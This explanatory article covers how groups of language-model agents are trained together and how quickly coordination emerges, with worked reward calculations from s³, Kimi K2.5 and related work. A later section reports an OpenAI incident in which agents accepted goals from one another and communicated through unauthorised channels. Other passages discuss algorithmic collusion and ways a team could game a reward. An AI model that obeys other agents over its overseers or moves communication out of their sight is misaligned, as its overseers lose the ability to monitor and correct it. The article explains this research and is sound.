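# Multi-agent training of language models and how fast cooperation emerges

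## What it means to train models together, and what "fast" means

Multi-agent training puts several AI agents in the same setting and updates them based on what happens there, so each agent learns while the others are also acting. Researchers have studied the problem in games and simulations for decades, but have only recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. By November 2026, some small groups of models had learned, within 200 updates of reinforcement learning, to share information and divide up a search. One reason to train models together is that a team can do in parallel what a single agent does in sequence. Another is safety. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a reason to study how groups of agents change under training.

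A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. It becomes an agent when software repeatedly runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back as new input, over many steps. These commands, known as tools, can run code, search the web or send a message to another agent.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is called the reward. In a group, the designer also has to decide who receives it. A team reward gives every member the same score for the group's result, while an individual reward scores each agent on its own success. Training changes the policy, the rule stored in the weights that turns an agent's history (everything it has seen so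 far) into its next action. The policy is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. It carries over from one task to the next, but the history usually starts empty each time.

### Whose weights change

People use the phrase "multi-agent system" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what, if anything, is learning.

The most common way to build a multi-agent system needs no training. Someone takes finished models, writes a prompt for each (one plans, one writes code, one checks it) and connects them. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual designs: a central agent that splits up the task, a debate in rounds, and a fixed set of roles. The models' weights don't change, so if the team does well, it is because of the models' existing abilities and the way someone designed the system.

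A developer can also train one model to direct helpers. The clearest public case is *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), in which the Chinese company Moonshot trained an orchestrator, an agent that creates sub-agents and assigns them work. The developers froze the sub-agents and treated their output like any other observation, so only the orchestrator learned. They did this because the correctness of the final answer does not show which sub-agents did their jobs, and because they expected training all the agents at once to be unstable. From the outside, a product with a trained orchestrator can look just like one whose model was only prompted to direct sub-agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) counts Kimi K2.5 as documented training of an orchestrator, but counts Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code only as evidence that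 a product offers sub-agents.

In joint training, several agents act together and the result is used to update the weights behind all of them. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four this way, with no leader or assigned roles. Zarov and colleagues jointly trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists that it could hire and fire, on episodes lasting more than five hours.

"Team" is a slightly misleading word because there is usually only one model. Each of the four agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments was a copy of the same small network, with its own history, private information and copy of the task. No agent could see another's reasoning, so information passed between them only when one agent sent a message and another opened it. In Avalon-M1, the "data engineer" and the "quantitative analyst" run on identical weights and differ only in the text and tools each has worked with.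 *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes team discussions in which one model likewise plays every participant.

Sharing weights makes coordination easier to learn, because an update that changes how agents phrase their messages also updates the agents that must read them. A result about four copies of one model is therefore fairly weak evidence about four agents from different developers that meet for the first time.

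### Coordination, cooperation, collusion

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, for good or bad ends. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating, and they would do so equally well if they all kept to the left. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) paired a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, with another trained on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. All the drivers had the same aim, and either rule works well when all drivers follow it.

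Cooperation is coordination that serves a goal the agents share or leaves them all better off, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others or breaks the rules the agents were given, as when rival petrol stations keep their prices up together. Hammond and colleagues report that after German stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. The definition is contested. Lawyers and economists usually mean something secret, and often intended, but it is hard to attribute an intention to a pricing program. Defining collusion by its effects avoids that problem but makes the label depend on who gets hurt, so two agents could exchange much the same messages in collusion as in harmless cooperation.

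### Three measures of speed

Agents can learn to coordinate "fast" in at least three senses. Training time is the number of weight updates before a behaviour appears. Calendar time is the date it appears, which may be earlier or later than people had forecast. Interaction time is how long the behaviour takes to appear after the agents meet, measured in hours or rounds of play.

Agents can coordinate quickly in interaction time without any training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt held a record of its last five games and did not mention the wider population. With three of the four language models they tried, the whole population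 had settled on a single letter by round 15, and populations of 200 took about as many rounds. This is very quick in interaction time, but there is no training time to measure because nobody updated any weights.

Jha and colleagues' teams are a different mixture. Two hundred updates is a short training run, but the result came ten years after small neural networks first learned to signal to one another. Whether that is early depends on what one expected of language models.

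Training time can be measured in games, hours or updates. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek with a team reward. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the game began. This took 132.3 million games but only 34 hours, because the system played many games at once. Using more experience per update reduced the number of updates needed but hardly changed the number of games, so an update count means little without knowing how much experience each update used. In the work of Jha and colleagues, every update compares eight separate team attempts at each problem.

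### Before language models

The networks in the early experiments started without a shared language, not even signals for yes and no. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained networks on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see how the last visitor left the switch and can flip it. At some point one of the prisoners must announce that everyone has visited the room, and a wrong announcement is fatal. The switch carries only one bit, and the networks had to invent a code for it.

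A signal earns no reward unless the receiver already reads it correctly, and the receiver can't learn to read it until the sender uses it consistently. Random exploration rarely produces both at once. Foerster and colleagues calculated that four agents have 4 to the power of 88,572 possible joint policies. With three agents, though, all of their methods found the best possible strategy within about 5,000 games. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, shows signalling beginning at roughly 3,500 games, when the agents began to outperform a control group whose switch did not work. The task was harder with four agents, and those that learned by plain trial and error with separate networks did no better than agents with no switch at all. This is some of the best early evidence of how much shared weights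 help.

Those prisoners wanted the same thing. A year later Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent an individual reward and looked at what happened when interests pulled apart. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would gain if all cooperated. Leibo and colleagues use a somewhat broader formal version. For two players, let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for being that cooperator. The conditions are

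R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The last condition gives players a motive to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0.

In one game studied by Leibo and colleagues, two players gathered apples and could also fire a beam that removed the rival for a while. Firing earned no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together than alone. Enlarging the agents' neural networks led to more defection in the apple game but less in the wolf game. The researchers' explanation is that extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, since aiming a beam at a moving rival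 is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. This suggests that more capable agents won't necessarily be more cooperative.

Simulated football gives the clearest picture of teamwork developing over a training run. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) drew two-a-side teams at random from a population of 32 learning agents. Besides the reward for goals, each player earned small individual rewards for actions such as running towards the ball. The weight given to these smaller rewards changed during training according to which players won matches. The players first moved at random, then all chased the ball, and much later began to spread out and pass.

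Liu and colleagues tested this by placing a player with the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate free on one side. After 5 billion steps of training, the player always tried to dribble through, but after 80 billion it looked for the pass. Over 100 trials per side, completed passes rose from 0 to 76 with the teammate on one side and from 31 to 56 with the teammate on the other. The evidence from ordinary matches is more mixed, since the overall rate of passing stayed flat and only passes of more than ten metres became common. Still, individual play seems to come before coordinated play. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), humanoid players also chased the ball individually at first, and shifted to coordinated play after 1.5 billion steps.

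This was extremely slow in training steps but quick in interaction time, since the test covered only the first five seconds of play.

### Where language models start

A language model already knows how to communicate in English when joint training begins. Jha and colleagues could therefore explain the task to their agents in English, describe the messaging tools and include an example message, so the agents didn't have to invent a code. In one task, each agent holds a number, and the team must list all the numbers in order. Although the agents had instructions for this from the start, about half the teams early in training still had a member that never sent its number. The agents still had to learn to carry out the exchange reliably by sending their number once, keeping track of who had reported and waiting for everybody.

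Models also pick up habits and norms from human text, and copies of one model pick up the same ones. These shared habits can help agents agree. When Ashery and colleagues offered the full alphabet, populations settled on the letter A, which most agents favoured before playing any games. Shared habits can also hurt a team when its agents need to make different choices. In Jha and colleagues' other task, a search through a branching maze, agents that could not communicate tended to try the same first door, so their teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third.

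It is therefore risky to compare 200 updates with 80 billion steps and conclude that coordination has become far easier to learn. The units differ, and, more importantly, the football players had to learn movement, ball control and teamwork in a single run, whereas the language models had learned most of their skills in earlier training that the 200 updates don't include. That earlier training was not always enough. In the maze, Jha and colleagues first had their agents imitate worked examples for 50 updates. When they skipped that step, reinforcement learning improved the teams only modestly, and four agents that could talk to each other had no significant advantage over four trained alone.

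## How several language models are trained at once

Jha and colleagues call their training method s³, for "simple scaling of swarms". It is a good first example because it has few parts, and most other team training methods change only some of them.

### The setting

The four copies of the model start work at the same time, and each can message one teammate or all of them. Agents earn no reward for messaging itself, and they may work alone and leave their messages unopened. The main limit on each agent is 8,192 tokens of generated text, shared among reasoning, tool calls and messages, plus a small reserve for the final answer in the number-sorting task.

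The agents work in parallel rather than in turns. The software that runs them generates each agent's text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens. If a message arrives in the middle of a piece, the software inserts a notice with the sender's name after the piece ends. An agent with nothing to do goes idle and generates no tokens until the next message arrives. Timing matters because a report that a branch is empty only helps a teammate that hasn't searched it yet. The software also draws new names for the agents before every attempt, so they can't learn a habit like "agent_1 always collects the numbers".

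Jha and colleagues model this setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, an action moves the world from one state to another, and the chances of each new state depend only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agents can't see the state and have to act on their own histories. "Decentralised" means that several agents each do this separately. In the maze, the state includes every agent's position, history, unread messages and remaining tokens. All the agents receive the same reward, and a solution is a set of policies that makes the average reward as high as possible. If every agent could see every history without using tokens, the team could act as a single agent controlling all four. Messages let the agents share some of that information, but they use up tokens.

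### One update, step by step

In the sorting task, each update begins with 32 problems. For each problem, the software assembles eight teams of four agents, each team with its own message board, which makes 256 teams and 1,024 agents. The maze runs use 16 problems and 128 teams. A maze attempt ends when an agent reaches the exit, or when every agent is idle or out of tokens. In the sorting task, the software prompts any agent that hasn't answered for its final list.

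A program then scores each team:

R = S × (1 − λ × u), with λ = 0.25

S is 1 if at least one agent reached the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of its total token allowance that the team used. A success therefore scores between 0.75 and 1, and a failure scores 0.

Next, the program compares the eight teams that attempted the same problem and gives each team an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the others:

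A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, each using half its allowance. They each score 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.219 and the standard deviation is 0.379, so the two successful teams each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58.

Every token from any member of a winning team now carries +1.73, and every token from a losing team carries −0.58. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the winning team's tokens more likely in the same context and the losing team's tokens less likely. It applies this only to text the agents wrote themselves, not to the tool results and teammates' messages in their context. The algorithm averages over the tokens within each team and then over teams, so writing more doesn't give a team more influence.

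New teams keep generating attempts while the trainer computes each update, so some attempts come from weights that are up to four updates old. In the maze, the trainer corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. It drops tokens whose ratio is below 0.2 or above 5. The sorting run uses 51,200 team attempts over 200 updates.

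A group of eight teams contributes to an update only if their scores differ. When all eight fail, for example, every advantage is zero. About 3% of sorting teams succeeded over the first 20 updates. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, about one group in five would have contained a success, so only about seven of the 32 problems in each update would have contributed to learning.

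Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. Suppose all eight teams succeed, four of them using 40% of their allowance and four using 50%. They score 0.9 and 0.875, and their advantages are +1 and −1. This 0.025 difference in score affects the weights about as much as the difference between success and failure did in the earlier example. So once teams succeed reliably, training mostly pushes them to succeed with less text. This fits the sorting task, where agents first repeated their broadcasts and later settled on one each.

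### Why failures cost nothing and only the best result counts

The token penalty applies only to teams that succeed, so a team that uses its whole allowance and fails is not penalized for the tokens. If failures carried the same penalty, they would score between 0 and −0.25. In a group where all eight teams failed, the team that gave up first would then score highest, and training would make giving up more likely. Most groups look like this early in training on a hard problem. Under the actual rule, all failures score the same, so these groups have no effect on training, and even the success with the largest penalty scores higher than any failure.

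The other choice was to reward the team's best result rather than the sum of its members' results. A sum would give larger teams a higher reward simply for being larger. Jha and colleagues also considered an average, but thought it would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agreed. When only the best result counts, three agents can pass on their numbers and leave the list to the fourth without losing any reward.

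The same rule rewards free riding. In the maze, a team with one lucky explorer and three idle agents would score slightly higher than a team that searched together and reached the exit just as fast, because idle agents use no tokens. The only disincentive is that lone explorers fail more often.

### Which agent deserves the credit

Suppose an agent in the maze wrongly reports that a branch is empty, and a teammate finds the exit anyway. The false report gets +1.73, like everything else the team wrote, while an excellent message in a losing team gets −0.58. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It exists for single agents too, since a long attempt contains good and bad steps, but in a team it is also unclear whose steps mattered.

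Jha and colleagues compare many teams instead of trying to answer that question for any particular attempt. Habits that are equally common among winners and losers cancel out, while those more common among winners slowly get stronger. This method takes little compute, but its signal is noisy, and the noise gets worse as teams grow because each agent accounts for a smaller part of the result.

Older research offers more precise methods. A "difference reward" gives an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. A "counterfactual baseline" is an estimate of what the team would have scored if the agent had acted differently. With language models, an exact answer would require rerunning the rest of the attempt for each agent, which takes a lot of compute when an attempt involves thousands of tokens. By May 2026, few researchers had tried such comparisons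 for single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* catalogues 84 works, of which 23 attach the training signal to agents and two attach it to messages. Only one of those two estimates what would have happened without the message. The works were hand-picked, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the field.

The simplest alternative is to reward each agent for its own success. In the maze, this worked about as well as a team reward. In the sorting task, where an agent's number is only useful to its teammates, many agents learned not to communicate.

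### Learning while the partners change

For each agent, its teammates are part of the environment, so that environment changes whenever they learn. If a teammate starts reading messages late, an early warning that used to help stops helping, even though the sender did nothing differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, methods that train each agent separately are not guaranteed to converge. Sharing weights between agents eases the problem, but each agent's environment still changes during training.

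Freezing the partners would remove the problem. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, argue that this can prevent an agent from learning to collaborate at all. They imagine two agents working on a hard question over two rounds. In the first round, an agent can give its best conventional answer, which earns R_ind, or offer a partial idea, which earns less, R_col. If the ideas come together, both agents earn a larger reward, R_syn, in the second round. When the partner collaborates with a fixed probability π, collaborating is the better choice only if

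π × (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

For example, with R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.3, the partner has to collaborate at least 75% of the time. If a frozen partner collaborates less often than that, an agent training with it correctly learns to work alone.

Park and colleagues also simulated longer games of 10 and 20 rounds. Against fixed partners that collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, the learner tended to avoid collaboration. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. These simulations used no language models. The researchers computed the second result as an equilibrium of the game, so it doesn't show that real training would reach that equilibrium. The argument also depends on the frozen partner being unreliable. A frozen sub-agent that nearly always does what the orchestrator asks is like a partner with π close to 1, which may be why freezing works for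 a system like Kimi K2.5.

### What other designs train and reward

Park and colleagues train language models through debate, using a method called MAPoRL. Several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and answer again. A verifier, another network trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer. The reward for an answer is a weighted average of its own score and the scores of all the agents' later answers. Suppose one round remains and both parts have equal weight. An agent whose own answer scores only 0.2 earns 0.55 if the group then averages 0.9, while an agent that scores 0.5 in a group that stays at 0.5 earns 0.5. So an agent can earn more by offering a promising but unfinished idea. This only partly solves the credit problem, because an agent is also rewarded for later improvements that had nothing to do with its idea.

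Liu, Chen and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, is closer to s³. It gives all agents one joint reward and compares a group of joint attempts, but the agents have separate weights and respond in synchronised turns. It also subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a group with nearly equal scores would barely change the weights. Each of the eight teams in the earlier example would get about +0.66 or −0.22. In one experiment, two models summarised the same Reddit post at the same time, one briefly and one at length. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, their overlap in vocabulary, and the number of transition words.

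A team could do well on such a measure by writing poor prose with plenty of "therefore" and "however". Because a good score for a team's work is often hard to write down, some of the same researchers tried preferences instead. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MAPL, in which an annotator sees two complete attempts and picks the better one. One version uses these choices to train a model that predicts the reward, then runs reinforcement learning with it. Another version updates the agents directly from the choices. On writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, MAPL came close to reinforcement learning with a well-defined reward, and the version with a reward model usually did better. The formal setup assumes that the annotator always ranks attempts by their true value, which is optimistic for human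 judges.

In MAPL, the researchers tried to improve agents that each saw only part of the situation by comparing their attempts with those of a system that saw everything, but this worked poorly on most tasks. Even an excellent attempt can be a bad example if no agent with a partial view could have known to act that way.

The developers of *Kimi K2.5* reward the orchestrator for the form of its teamwork as well as the result, at least at first. Its reward has three parts:

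r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because an untrained orchestrator can easily end up doing everything itself. Alone, this reward would encourage it to launch sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The third part is the quality of the final result. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

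They also limit the orchestrator by the length of the longest chain of work, not by the total amount. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. This counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps lowers the count to 16, although the total work is the same. Launching ten more sub-agents on trivial jobs would not lower it. In its announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot reports that the trained orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

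Avalon-M1 falls between this and s³. It has a chief executive, like Kimi's orchestrator, but its specialists are also trained. According to Jha and colleagues, who compare it with their own method, Zarov and colleagues add up the rewards of all the agents and penalise an organisation that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. Both choices favour larger teams whether or not the extra members help. Any agent can also read a teammate's full record, so a gain could come from one agent that in effect sees everything. Avalon-M1 is therefore a less clean experiment than s³, but it is closer to what a company might deploy. Its model has 120 billion parameters, compared with 0.6 and 1.7 billion for the models in s³, and it works on much longer tasks.

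The most direct attempt to assign credit to messages is CoSIR, the method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Agents have to find the option with the highest total in a table of ratings, each −1, 0 or +1, but each agent has seen only some of the ratings. The table is simple enough for a program to calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. The program takes the probability p that each agent should give the correct option and adds up −log₂ p across the team. This sum, called team surprisal, is lower when the team has better information. A message gets credit for the number of bits by which it reduces team surprisal. For example, a message that raises the probability of the correct option from 25% to 50% for each of two listeners gets two bits of credit. Repeating something the listeners already know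 gets none, and a question gets the credit that a truthful reply would get.

To prevent cheating, a rating earns a reward only if it is correct and the speaker has seen it or heard it from somebody, and fabrication carries a penalty. The researchers then tested three models on seven collaboration tasks that weren't in the training, and all three improved on all seven. This is good evidence that habits of sharing can carry over from a toy problem to other tasks. But a program can calculate the value of a message only when it can work through every possibility, which isn't feasible for a discussion about something like the design of a large piece of software.

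### What the laboratories have disclosed

Outside researchers know little about whether the leading laboratories train their strongest models this way. Moonshot has published its method, which keeps the sub-agents frozen and so isn't joint training. As of May 2026, public material on Claude Code and OpenAI's coding product Codex did not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train coordination, though it included an account of sixteen copies of Claude building a compiler together.

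*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) confirms that OpenAI both trains and deploys systems of agents that communicate about a shared task. In most training and evaluation settings the agents are supposed to be isolated, but in "some fraction of samples" a model can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. OpenAI is also building training environments meant to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, after some of its agents accepted goals from one another.

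OpenAI has not disclosed the fraction, the number of agents or the number of updates. It also has not said whether the whole group shares a score, or whether the agents that receive the work learn from the result along with the one that delegates it. Its description would fit either an orchestrator with frozen helpers, as at Moonshot, or full joint training with a team reward. The difference matters because OpenAI believes its agents picked up the habit of communicating through unauthorised channels during this training, and only joint training would have directly rewarded the helpers for what their messages did for the group.

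## How many training updates coordination takes

Because the laboratories disclose so little, the best public evidence on training time comes from very small models. In the most detailed record, from Jha and colleagues, four copies of Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B learned a number-sorting task in 200 updates.

The private numbers are whole numbers from 1 to 99, written out in English, and a correct list includes any repeats. Sorting four numbers is easy even for a model this small, so the hard part is gathering them in one place. An agent that received no information would have to guess the other three numbers, with odds worse than one in 100,000, so a team that succeeds regularly must be passing information.

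Jha and colleagues tested the teams on 32 problems held out of training, with six attempts at each. The teams succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93.2% of the time after 200 updates. They did so even though, unlike the agents in the maze, they never trained on demonstrations of good teamwork.

Other teams learned by imitation instead. After each batch of attempts, the trainer made everything the successful teams had written more likely and ignored the failures. With the same number of attempts and updates, these teams reached only 34.9%. Success was rare at first, so there were only about eight winning teams per update to copy, and imitation copied their wasted messages along with the useful ones. The few imitation teams in which every agent broadcast its number exactly once succeeded 58 percentage points more often than teams that used direct messages on the same problem. Reinforcement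 learning compares teams on the same problem, so it picks up this difference much faster.

The gap between the two methods may be somewhat inflated. Jha and colleagues list a learning rate for the sorting task that is a twentieth of the one they used for imitation in the maze. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and imitation might have done better with larger steps. A third set of teams, whose members were each rewarded only for their own answer, reached 12.5%, mainly because many agents stopped sharing.

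### From silence to one broadcast each

Early in training, most failures happened because agents didn't get the information they needed from their teammates. In 53% of the failed teams, some agent never sent a message. In another 17%, an agent asked for its teammates' numbers without giving its own, and in 10%, an agent never read a message it was sent. Only about 9% of failures involved an agent that had all four numbers but wrote the list incorrectly.

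Early in training, agents' failure to send messages seems to have come more from long reasoning than from reluctance to share. At update 5, a typical agent wrote 700 to 880 words of private reasoning before it did anything. By then a teammate's message had often arrived, and the notice led the agent to check its inbox. Among agents whose first turn ended with such a notice, 37% to 42% never sent a message, compared with 11% to 13% of the others. This is a correlation, and agents that started slowly may have been less reliable anyway, but it fits with later training, when agents learned to send their numbers before any notice could arrive.

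Teams in which every agent sent at least one message mostly used direct messages at first, then switched partway through training to broadcasts, which they tended to repeat. By some measures they were getting worse at this point. Around update 100, the share of messages that agents sent on their first turn had dropped from 50% to 33%. In the repeated-broadcast phase, turns per agent peaked at 10.6, and messages grew from 56 to 74 characters as agents combined their own number with a request for everyone else's.

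After that, agents cut nearly all unnecessary communication and reasoning. By the end, each member broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams. Agents sent 95% of messages on their first turn, and the share that checked their inbox before sending had fallen from 20% to 0.4%. A typical message was 41 characters long, and the reasoning before an agent's first action had shrunk to 65 words. Teams' token use fell from about a third of their allowance to about 3%.

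The order of these changes makes sense given the reward. Over the first 100 updates, teams with one broadcast per agent had a success rate 30 percentage points higher than teams with direct messages on the same problem, and teams that repeated their broadcasts had a 25-point advantage. So early training favored broadcasting, whether or not agents repeated themselves. In the second half of training, these advantages shrank to 7 and 4 points because most teams were succeeding, and the token penalty had more influence on which teams scored best.

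Most of the remaining failures were clerical. In 83% of the teams that failed in the second half of training, an agent had all four numbers but miscopied one, dropped or duplicated one, or put them in the wrong order.

### What the prompt had already explained

Some of this came from the prompt. Besides describing the task and the tools, it explained the token penalty and included instructions to match each number with its sender and collect one number per agent. Its example message was a broadcast: "My private number is forty-two (42). Please share your own assignment."

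This example clearly influenced the agents' messages. The request in its second sentence appeared in 23% of messages late in training. When agents misstated their own number, they wrote "forty-two" 25% of the time and no other wrong number more than 4% of the time.

The agents learned from the reward to send before reading, to keep their first thoughts short, and to prefer broadcasts to direct messages. Jha and colleagues had not told them to do any of these things. The agents also learned how many messages to send, which the instructions left open apart from a warning against repeating things just to stay active. In effect, training took a procedure the model could already carry out occasionally and made it routine.

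### Hugging Face's repeat of the experiment

In November 2026, Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul of Hugging Face repeated the sorting task with the same model in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the first post in a tutorial series on agent teams. They used TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning software. Their main run lasted 75 updates, each with 256 team attempts, as in the original. Average success rose from 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five, according to *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

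That run used eight of Nvidia's H200 processors. The tutorial offers a cheaper version that takes about five hours on two H200s and costs roughly $50. It stops after 50 updates of about 150 team attempts each, or about 7,500 attempts in all, compared with 19,200 in the main run and 51,200 in Jha and colleagues' experiment. When the TRL developers ran this version on two H100s, it took 4.8 hours, and the trained teams succeeded 60.9% of the time on held-out problems.

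The teams in the 75-update run had learned to succeed but not to be efficient. They sent more messages at the end than at the start, 6.3 per team compared with 3.5, and every agent broadcast exactly once in only 18% of teams. They generated about 8,000 tokens per attempt, down from 12,800, whereas Jha and colleagues' teams ended at roughly 1,100, judging from their scores. Burtenshaw and Rasul seem to have stopped training in the middle of the phase of repeated broadcasts. The number of updates needed therefore depends on what counts as coordination. Most of the success came within 75 updates, but the efficient routine took closer to 200.

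Even untidy coordination used far fewer tokens than repeated attempts without training. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, reports that untrained teams solved 37.5% of problems with eight attempts at each, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. Trained teams solved far more with one attempt and about 8,000 tokens per problem.

In the held-out test for the 75-update run, the teams solved 26 of 32 problems. With so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. The 82.3% success rate from the end of training is based on many more attempts, but they all come from one run.

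Still, the repeat matters because Jha and colleagues trained each kind of team only once. A single run can go well by luck, and their six attempts per problem all test the same trained model, so they don't show how reliably training produces such a model. Success rose steeply in all three runs so far, which used two sets of software. All three used the same model and task, so they give little indication of how long a different team would take to learn something else.

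### Why larger teams are harder

Suppose one agent is collecting everyone's numbers in a team of N. It needs N − 1 successful transfers, each of which includes sending a number, reading it and recording it correctly. If each transfer works independently with probability q, the agent ends up with every number with probability

q^(N−1)

With q = 0.8, a given agent's chance of getting the full set is 0.8³ = 0.51 in a team of four but 0.8¹⁵ = 0.035 in a team of sixteen. The team's odds are somewhat better because any member could be the one that gets the full set. Adding the members' chances gives an upper bound of N × q^(N−1), which is 0.56 for sixteen agents. The true figure would be lower because agents tend to fail together. If one agent never sends its number, no other agent can complete the list.

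For the collecting agent to get every number 90% of the time, no more than 3.5% of transfers can fail in a team of four, and no more than 0.7% in a team of sixteen.

Agents in larger teams also have more to keep track of. If every agent broadcasts once, a team of four produces 12 deliveries and a team of sixteen produces 240. An agent with three teammates can be in eight situations, depending on which of them have reported so far, and one with fifteen teammates can be in 32,768. An agent could learn what to do in each of eight situations separately, but with 32,768 it needs a general rule, such as waiting until it has heard from fifteen different senders.

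Jha and colleagues tested whether their agents had learned such a rule by putting the model trained in teams of four into larger teams, without further training. They report the results mainly as leads over the comparison teams, but most of the success rates can be worked out. With eight agents, the trained teams led the imitation teams by 52.6 percentage points and succeeded more than 25 times as often, which implies success rates of about 55% and 2%. With twelve agents, the trained teams led both sets of comparison teams by 17.7 points. Both sets probably had success rates near zero, which would put the trained teams at about 18%.

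| Agents | Chance that one agent hears from all the others, if q = 0.8 | Deliveries if each agent broadcasts once | Success of the model trained in fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 12 | 93% |
| 8 | 21% | 56 | about 55% |
| 12 | 9% | 132 | about 18% |
| 16 | 3.5% | 240 | low |

The routine still succeeded at least 85% of the time in a slightly larger team of six agents. It worked about half the time in a team twice the original size and mostly failed in teams larger than that.

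This drop is steeper than the formula predicts if transfers stay as reliable as they were in teams of four. If the collecting agent's chance were 93% with three teammates, each transfer would work about 97.7% of the time, and success would still be about 85% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. So something besides the number of transfers must get worse as the team grows. The agents may have learned something closer to "wait for three messages" than to "wait for everyone", or they may lose track of messages in longer inboxes. Longer lists also create more chances for the copying errors that caused most of the remaining failures in teams of four.

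Jha and colleagues didn't train larger teams, so it is unclear how many updates sixteen agents would need. Learning would probably start slowly, because few teams would succeed at first.

### When the score rises but one partner waits

In the sorting task, a rising score is good evidence of cooperation because no agent can succeed alone. In many other tasks, an agent can succeed alone, so a rising score is weaker evidence. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to play three simple video games with a team reward, then examined what each agent was doing.

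The setup is the same in each game. At every decision, the model chooses from a short list of currently possible actions, such as cleaning a patch of dirt or picking up an onion, and ordinary software computes the individual movements. All the agents share one frozen base model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change.

In Cleanup, seven agents eat apples from an orchard that keeps growing only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing directly. One of the trained models reached about 93 apples per episode, up from zero. In a run that Mao and Perrault examined closely, three agents ate, three cleaned and ate nothing, and the seventh hardly moved. The agents divided the labour without being assigned roles, though the seventh may have contributed nothing.

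When Mao and Perrault replaced the private adapters with a single shared one, the team averaged only 0.1 apples. All the agents behaved alike, so sometimes they all cleaned and sometimes they all ate. Sharing weights helps in the sorting task, where every agent should do the same thing, but it can hurt when agents need to do different things. The comparison comes from one training run per version, though the difference is very large.

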